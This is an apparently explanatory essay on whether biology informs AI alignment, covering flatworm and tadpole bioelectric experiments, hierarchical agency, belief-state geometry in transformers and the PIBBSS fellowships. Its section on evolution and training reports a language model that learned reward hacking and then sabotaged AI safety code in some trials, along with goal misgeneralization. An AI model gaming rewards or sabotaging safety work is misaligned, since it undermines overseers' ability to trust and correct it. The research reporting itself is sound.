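Another flatworm experiment fits the idea of a rewritten target less well. In *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* (2015), Emmons-Bell and colleagues removed the heads of *Girardia dorotocephala* worms and briefly blocked their gap junctions. Some worms grew heads like those of three other species, including the shape of the brain and the distribution of stem cells. The heads of close relatives were the easiest to produce. The changes did not last, and within weeks the worms began to remodel their heads again, as Neuroscience News reported in *Biologists Induce Flatworms to Grow Heads and Brains of Other Species*. Either the original target survived somewhere the drug did not affect, or the drug pushed the tissue into a temporary state. The researchers' computer model of the cells and the physical processes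 acting on them reproduced the changes in shape quantitatively.

### Goals or feedback

Levin and his critics both expect each of these results to have a physical mechanism. They disagree about whether it helps to describe the mechanism as having a goal, and about whether such goals are like those of an animal.

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, criticise the idea of goal-directedness used by Levin, with whom Friston has also written papers. They call it "monolithic" because it treats very different processes, such as negative feedback and planning, as one thing. In negative feedback, a system detects that it has left some state and acts to return to it, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature or a body does when it sweats to bring down a fever. In planning, a system predicts the results of different actions and chooses among them. Beni and Friston reserve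 full agency for systems that plan, and they don't think groups of cells building tissues and organs have the same kind of agency as whole organisms. The flatworm experiments give no sign of planning, since a worm that keeps regrowing two heads behaves like a negative feedback system whose target state has been changed.

Bourrat and Barron, whose relocation test excludes most tissues, complain that Levin often leaves it unclear whether he thinks cells have goals or only act as if they do. They use worker bees to illustrate the risk of goal language. Biologists once thought that workers existed to serve their queen, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control her. Bourrat and Barron also note that researchers have had unusual success rearranging and grafting flatworm tissue. This makes flatworms a favourable case for Levin but a poor guide to how tissues behave in general.

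Levin and Resnik answer the charge that cells are "just following chemistry" by pointing out that human brains follow chemistry too. They compare explaining a tissue only by its molecules to explaining a computer by the physics of its electrons without mentioning the program. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks chemistry rules out goals, but Beni and Friston don't hold that view. They argue that feedback and planning are different. A thermostat and a chess program differ in this way even though both are electronic.

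Levin and Resnik's other arguments are practical. One is that a small intervention can set off a large and orderly response, as when a 24-hour treatment led an animal to regrow a leg over a year and a half. But pressing the start button on a washing machine also sets off a long and orderly process. The small trigger shows that the system can carry out the details without further instructions. This is useful to know, but many systems without goals can do the same.

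Levin and Resnik's better argument is that knowing the relevant genes and proteins had not led anyone to these results, and that researchers found them by borrowing ideas from the study of behaviour. If so, talk of goals has been useful as a source of hypotheses. But it is hard to know what biologists would have found without it, and Levin and Resnik accept that only decades of work show how fruitful an approach is. A quicker test would be to have some researchers predict the results of new interventions from goals, and others from circuit models, before anyone runs the experiments.

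The dispute is partly about what "goal" means. Levin and Resnik say that a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory or behavioural science let a researcher predict and control it well. By that definition a feedback mechanism can have a goal, so showing that feedback explains the flatworm results doesn't refute them. The newt and flatworm experiments also support Ammann's claim that living things can pursue ends without using a brain. However, many worries about advanced AI concern systems that plan, and these experiments provide little evidence about planning.

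### Cancer and agents made of other agents

Levin's cancer experiments concern what happens when cells stop contributing to the body. Cancer cells tend to have a less negative voltage inside than healthy ones. A 2022 review, *Bioelectric Dysregulation in Cancer Initiation, Promotion, and Progression*, gives about −60 millivolts for normal human breast cells and −13 for breast cancer cells taken from patients. Those figures don't show whether the abnormal voltage causes cancer or results from it. The 2026 review *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?* concludes that it is a consequence of cancer and, in some contexts, also helps drive it.

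Chernet and Levin (2014), in *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, tested whether the electrical state of distant cells affects tumour formation. They put human cancer genes, such as a mutant form of KRAS, into frog tadpoles, which developed growths that resembled tumours. The cells in these growths multiplied too much and had enlarged nuclei, and the growths were acidic, short of oxygen and attracted white blood cells. When the researchers added ion channels that made cells elsewhere in the body more negative inside, significantly fewer growths formed. A cancer gene's effect therefore depended partly on the electrical state of distant cells, at least in tadpoles.

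Ammann uses cancer to explain hierarchical agency, in which parts and wholes both behave like agents. In her interview on The Cognitive Revolution, she said that her cells are usually "nicely aligned" with what she wants to do, but in cancer some cells become disconnected from the information in the rest of the body and begin to act against its goals. Levin describes the difference using the "cognitive light cone", the size in space and time of the largest goal a system can pursue. A single cell regulates its own chemistry over micrometres and minutes, whereas a connected network of cells can restore a whole limb. On this account, a cell that disconnects from the network pursues only its own small goals.

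Natural selection also explains cancer, since mutant cells that divide faster leave more descendants. This explanation is compatible with the tadpole experiment, which suggests that signals from the rest of the body affect whether such cells form a growth.

Ammann hopes that an account of what keeps levels aligned will help with the familiar worry that training an AI toward one goal may produce a system that pursues another. Similarly, evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who have goals of their own. Game theory describes how agents at the same level, such as two firms, respond to each other. Ammann asks what a "vertical game theory" would look like, one that describes how agents at different levels respond to each other, such as a firm and its employees or a body and its cells. When Labenz asked whether there were any simple insights yet, Ammann said that very clear results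 were "a struggle".

Jan Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, where Ammann has also worked, and he is trying to develop such a theory. In an interview with Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he gave the example of a cult that takes agency away from its members, even though they approve of what they are doing and their preferences match the cult's. Nothing would be wrong with this under a theory based only on whether preferences agree.

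Existing mathematics covers parts of the problem. Social choice theory describes how individual preferences combine into a group decision, but it cannot easily express a company's desire for more loyal employees. Market models describe influence in both directions, though Kulveit thinks trading is too limited to represent everything people do to one another. He wants a theory in which a group is the same type of thing as its members, so that the same mathematics works when groups join into larger groups.

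Kulveit had no such theory in 2024. He called the project "a bit of a moonshot" in the interview, and in *Hierarchical agency*, posted that November, he described a good formalism as a critical missing piece for AI alignment. One partial result comes from Watson (2023), *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, which measures how much more agency a whole has than its parts by how well it resolves conflicts between them, including by giving up short-term gains. But a cult can also be very good at resolving conflicts between its members, so this measure alone may not distinguish a cult from Kulveit's example of a healthy group, a family whose members gain agency by belonging to it. Few people work on such questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* puts the number at 5 to 10 full-time researchers for a wider area that includes Kulveit's work.

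Kulveit expects the problem to become practical as companies and states hand more of their thinking to AI. These institutions treat people fairly well partly because they need people. He compares the danger to states that get their income from oil or diamonds and so depend less on their citizens, which he thinks tends to weaken democracy. Filan replied that Norway and Australia are resource-rich democracies. Kulveit answered that countries that had decent institutions before they became wealthy from resources may develop differently, and that he was describing a tendency.

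The comparison with cancer has a weakness. A body's cells descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a liver cell's genes can reach the next generation through the body's eggs or sperm. Natural selection therefore favours cells that cooperate. People and AI systems have no such shared inheritance, so whatever keeps an AI-run company serving people would have to work without it.

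### What biologists now propose for AI

Pezzulo and Levin take five design principles for AI from living things:

- parts that act with some independence at every scale
- growth by assembling components that are themselves active
- continual rebuilding of abilities
- making use of the constraints that come with a physical body
- constant signalling, which lets parts organise themselves and lets larger goals direct them

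They ask why nobody has built machines that solve problems as flexibly as organisms do, and they want to help build autonomous, resilient systems. These aims concern capability. The introduction lists alignment among the field's technical questions, but the stated purpose of their principles is more advanced machine intelligence. Levin's laboratory receives research funding from Astonishing Labs, a company that wants to work on AI inspired by biology.

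Some of the abilities they admire could make AI harder to control. They praise organisms for setting new goals, but people who deploy an AI system usually want it to keep the goals they gave it. Finding new ways to reach an existing goal can also cause trouble. This flexibility helps a newt when its cells build a normal kidney tubule in an unfamiliar way, but an AI system with the wrong goal could use it to get around safeguards.

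The signalling principle is closest to Ammann's concerns, because the tadpole experiment suggests that signals from the rest of a body can restrain cells that carry a cancer gene. To use this principle for AI safety, researchers would need to know which signals have this effect and whether they still work on a part capable enough to ignore or fake them.

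## Tests on AI systems and the record of PIBBSS

When PIBBSS announced its first fellowship, it listed several analogies that had already helped alignment researchers. One came from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues compared the training of AI systems to evolution.

### Evolution and training

Evolution selected organisms for passing on their genes, yet it produced humans, who want friendship, status and sweet food, and who use contraception. When sweet food was scarce and nourishing, an appetite for it helped them reproduce. Training could likewise produce an AI system with goals other than the intended one. If two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training task, rewarding that behaviour can't determine which goal the system learns. Ammann gave the example of evolution in her interview on The Cognitive Revolution, adding that she was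 leaving out some nuance.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who taught himself neuroscience, objected to the comparison with evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). Evolution built the brain, which then learns over a lifetime. Byrnes expects people to write an AI's learning algorithm themselves, so the programmer would correspond to evolution and training to a single lifetime.

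Quintin Pope made a related argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The "sharp left turn" is a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead and its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope points out that evolution could change only genes, which set up a brain's reward circuits and learning rules. It could not edit what a person came to want, whereas training adjusts the network directly. Pope has also argued that people like ice cream because their brains reward them for eating it, so designers should avoid rewarding behaviour they don't want.

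These objections rule out many of the conclusions people have drawn from the comparison. We can't use human history to estimate how likely training is to go wrong, or how suddenly. But the original argument needs only the claim that rewarding behaviour does not fully determine the goal behind it, and that can also be true of lifetime learning. Byrnes does not find his own objection reassuring, and much of his work is about how brain-like AI could end up with dangerous motives.

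Experiments have since produced the effect in trained networks. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

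In November 2025, Anthropic reported a more worrying case in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. Researchers gave a language model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

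Pope's advice accounts for the cheating, which the training rewarded, but not the sabotage. The evolutionary comparison doesn't account for the remedy either, because natural selection has nothing like an instruction that changes what a rewarded act means. The analogy pointed to a real danger, but researchers had to study neural networks to learn when it occurs and what reduces it.

### An ideal observer's beliefs inside a transformer

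PIBBSS is more closely connected to another test, which applies a theory called computational mechanics. The theory grew out of research on how predictable chaotic systems are. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used it in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to predict what the inside of a trained transformer should look like.

Their small example is a source that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random 0 or 1. An observer who knows the rule but joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit to appear is 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as the random digit, so the observer gives a probability of 2/3 to a fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to a fixed 0. If a second 0 appears, the first must have been the random digit, and the next digit has to be 1.

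In general, if *b*(*i*) is the observer's probability that the source is in hidden state *i*, then after seeing symbol *x* the new probability of state *j* is

*b′*(*j*) = Σᵢ *b*(*i*) × P(*x*, *j* | *i*) / P(*x*).

Here P(*x*, *j* | *i*) is the probability that a source in state *i* emits *x* and moves to state *j*, and P(*x*) is the overall probability the observer had assigned to *x*.

An observer who has seen 0 and then 1 knows that a random digit comes next, followed by a 0. One who has seen 1 and then 0 can't tell whether the next digit is a fixed 0 or a fixed 1. Both should give even odds on the next digit, but their beliefs about later digits differ. The theory therefore suggests that a network trained only to predict the next symbol will still distinguish between the two situations.

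Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on harder sources. One source had three hidden states, so any belief about its current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs an ideal observer passes through form a fractal in that triangle. The network's final layer holds 64 numbers at each position in the text. The researchers used linear regression to look for a two-dimensional projection of these numbers that matched the beliefs, and the one they found closely reproduced the fractal.

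Regression can find patterns that aren't there, so the researchers also shuffled which belief went with which network activity. The fractal then collapsed to the middle of the triangle. In a second source, many different beliefs gave the same odds for the next symbol. Distances between the network's internal states matched distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31.

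The paper lists Adam Shai and Lucas Teixeira as affiliated with PIBBSS. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd (2024) named Shai's approach as a highlight of the programme's record. Kidd works at MATS, another programme that trains alignment researchers. In a comment on the post, Ammann called the support for Shai "a pretty great example" of what PIBBSS can do, but said the ideas were already relatively mature.

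The result is weaker evidence for Ammann's strategy than this history suggests. An ideal observer is a model of perfect reasoning, so in her scheme the work combines idealisation with tinkering. It does show that a theory with no reference to substrate can predict the internal structure of a trained network. But the principle involved is probability theory, which people could learn without studying organisms. Looking for the same geometry in an animal's neurons would more directly test her premise that brains and machines share principles.

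### From toy sources to language models

The 2024 experiments used sources with three to five hidden states and did not test whether the networks use the beliefs they represent. PIBBSS also supported *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which describes how attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, carries out a restricted form of belief updating.

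Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested six openly available language models. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 symbols generated by 40 hidden processes, 30 of them designed for the study. Regression on the models' internal activity recovered the ideal beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the relevant activity with activity representing an unrelated belief made the models' predictions much worse, so the models rely on it. The researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, so the study does not show what happens where prediction fails.

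Results are less clear for ordinary language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had one model write text while a hidden variable with eight states subtly influenced its word choices, then trained a small transformer on that text. Regression recovered the ideal beliefs about the variable with an R² of 0.49. A comparison model, trained on text in which the states came in no particular order, reached 0.41. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current state, and only about 0.08 reflects knowledge of how the states change.

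*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes a search of Google's Gemma-2-9B for belief-like shapes that had not been planted there. Five of 13 candidates passed a test of whether the whole shape predicted the next word better than its best single component. Only one of the five also had support from an experiment that altered the model's activity. That candidate seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but it failed the more demanding half of the prediction test.

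Two other studies are about how a network represents a world with many parts. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five independent processes at once. The networks ended up using about 10 dimensions, which is the number needed to track each process separately (5 × 2 = 10). Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

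In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended this to processes that respond to each other, which they treat as interacting agents. A transformer trained on the joint behaviour of two such agents kept separate beliefs about each, and the researchers could change its beliefs about one agent at a time. Ammann had told Labenz that she wanted something like interpretability for interacting agents, and that the field was "extremely far away" from it. This result is a small step towards it, since the agents are simple automata and the network observes them without interacting with them.

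### What the fellowships produced

PIBBSS ran its first summer programme in 2022, bringing together 20 fellows and 14 mentors for 12 weeks. The fellows included about five philosophers, four brain or cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, and three biologists. The organisers judged that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress and that the programme made a significant difference to 12. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, eight said the programme was at least as good a use of their time as the alternative.

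The organisers were most disappointed that too little of this progress was available for others to read by the end of the summer. They thought this was partly because academics tend to hold ideas back for a formal paper. The organisers also struggled with the epistemic translation that the programme was set up to do, which meant carrying ideas from fields such as evolutionary biology over to current machine learning. This was partly because fellows did not know enough about machine learning.

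Ammann and Nešić report that the 2023 programme had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors worked with one fellow and some with two, while a handful of fellows worked alone. The organisers added progress reports and a public symposium, and were considerably happier with the research than before. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote about using liability law to make AI developers pay for the risks they create. Matthew Lutz drew on earlier research on army ants to ask what groups of language models might do that a single model can't.

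Ammann suggests that neuroscience can guide research on the insides of AI models. In feedback, one fellow reported learning that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might yield nothing useful, but also thought a general theory of biological and artificial networks might be possible.

By 2024, fellows were working more with present-day AI systems. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied the features that a common interpretability tool extracts from language models and found that they do not occur independently. Of the 12 projects listed, the two that draw most plainly on natural systems are Aron Vallinder's, on cultural evolution among language models, and Jan Bauer's, which uses computational neuroscience to study how models learn from a prompt. PIBBSS says six of eight mentors rated the outcome at least 7 out of 10, but because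 the projects varied in how plainly they drew on natural systems, those ratings do not necessarily support the idea behind the fellowship.

Ammann had told Labenz that clear results were still scarce, and in her comment on Kidd's post she wrote that after two years she "wasn't entirely happy" with the concrete research. She had seen many promising theories fail for lack of contact with experiment. From the start of 2024, PIBBSS therefore looked for theoretical work that could make testable predictions about real systems.

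Kidd, who gave $25,000, had the opposite worry, that PIBBSS was giving up unusual ideas for mainstream interpretability, which other programmes already support. A mentor replied that having 10 to 20% of fellows do such work would improve the rest. Kidd also wanted PIBBSS to publish how it selects people and projects, and the 2024 fellowship lead agreed that it did not do this very well. Another commenter doubted that foundational research would be used even if it succeeded. The commenter argued that if AI improves gradually, companies will prefer easier methods that depend on gradual progress, and if it improves suddenly, they will probably have relied on those methods anyway.

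Nobody has compared the fellows with similar people who did not take part. PIBBSS picked applicants who already had research experience and an interest in AI risk, and some of them would have moved into the field regardless. The figure of 12 fellows comes from the organisers' own estimate of what would have happened without the fellowship. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give a better estimate, but it would still measure the value of a funded summer with a mentor. Testing whether ideas from natural systems help would require comparing projects that use them with projects that don't, preferably with judges who don't know which is which.

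The organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence, has kept growing. It ran a fellowship in London in summer 2026 and recruited about 20 researchers for its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS says it has more than 73 alumni. Applicants no longer need a project in mind, because the organisers match them with mentors and help them develop one during the interviews. The organisation also advertised two-year posts on the mathematical foundations of AI with the Fields Institute in Toronto, and it helps run a fellowship in technical alignment with Iliad.

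### Agents that researchers can now study

Capable AI agents now exist, which eases the problem of epistemic access. Ehrlich and colleagues mention AI agents that coordinated to infiltrate digital infrastructure and ants that solve geometry problems together. Researchers can run today's agents and watch how they divide up a task or respond to a shutdown order, which provides better evidence about them than an ant colony can.

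PIBBSS's leadership had already answered this point in the discussion of Kidd's post. They conceded that current AI systems are arguably closer than organisms to the AI that worries people, but said that these systems are "still proxies nonetheless" and that forgetting this leads to mistakes. Their reply does not cover questions about the agents people already use.

Better access also makes Ammann's strategy easier to test. Lutz could use army ants to predict what a group of language models will do, then run the group to check. If such predictions were repeatedly no better than those of someone who knew only about language models, that would be stronger evidence against the strategy than a single failed analogy.

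Ammann now works on other projects. In 2024 she joined Safeguarded AI, which aims to check an AI system's actions against a mathematical model of the world and prove that they stay within agreed limits. A few months later, she commented on Kidd's post that she still saw "a lot of value" in studying the principles of intelligent behaviour across different systems, and that AI safety needs a basis in rigorous scientific understanding. Before the move, she had told Labenz that bioengineering was a good model for alignment work. Bioengineers use theory to build simulations, do most of their testing there, and only occasionally test the result on a living organism.

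She also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) with Kulveit and others. The paper develops Kulveit's worry about institutions that no longer need people, and argues that people could lose control of economies, states and cultures gradually, without a sudden seizure of power. Ammann's 2022 question about what keeps markets tied to human welfare also concerned institutions' dependence on people. In the interview, she said that societies had struggled to adapt their institutions to the Industrial Revolution, and that people have less chance to correct course when change comes faster.
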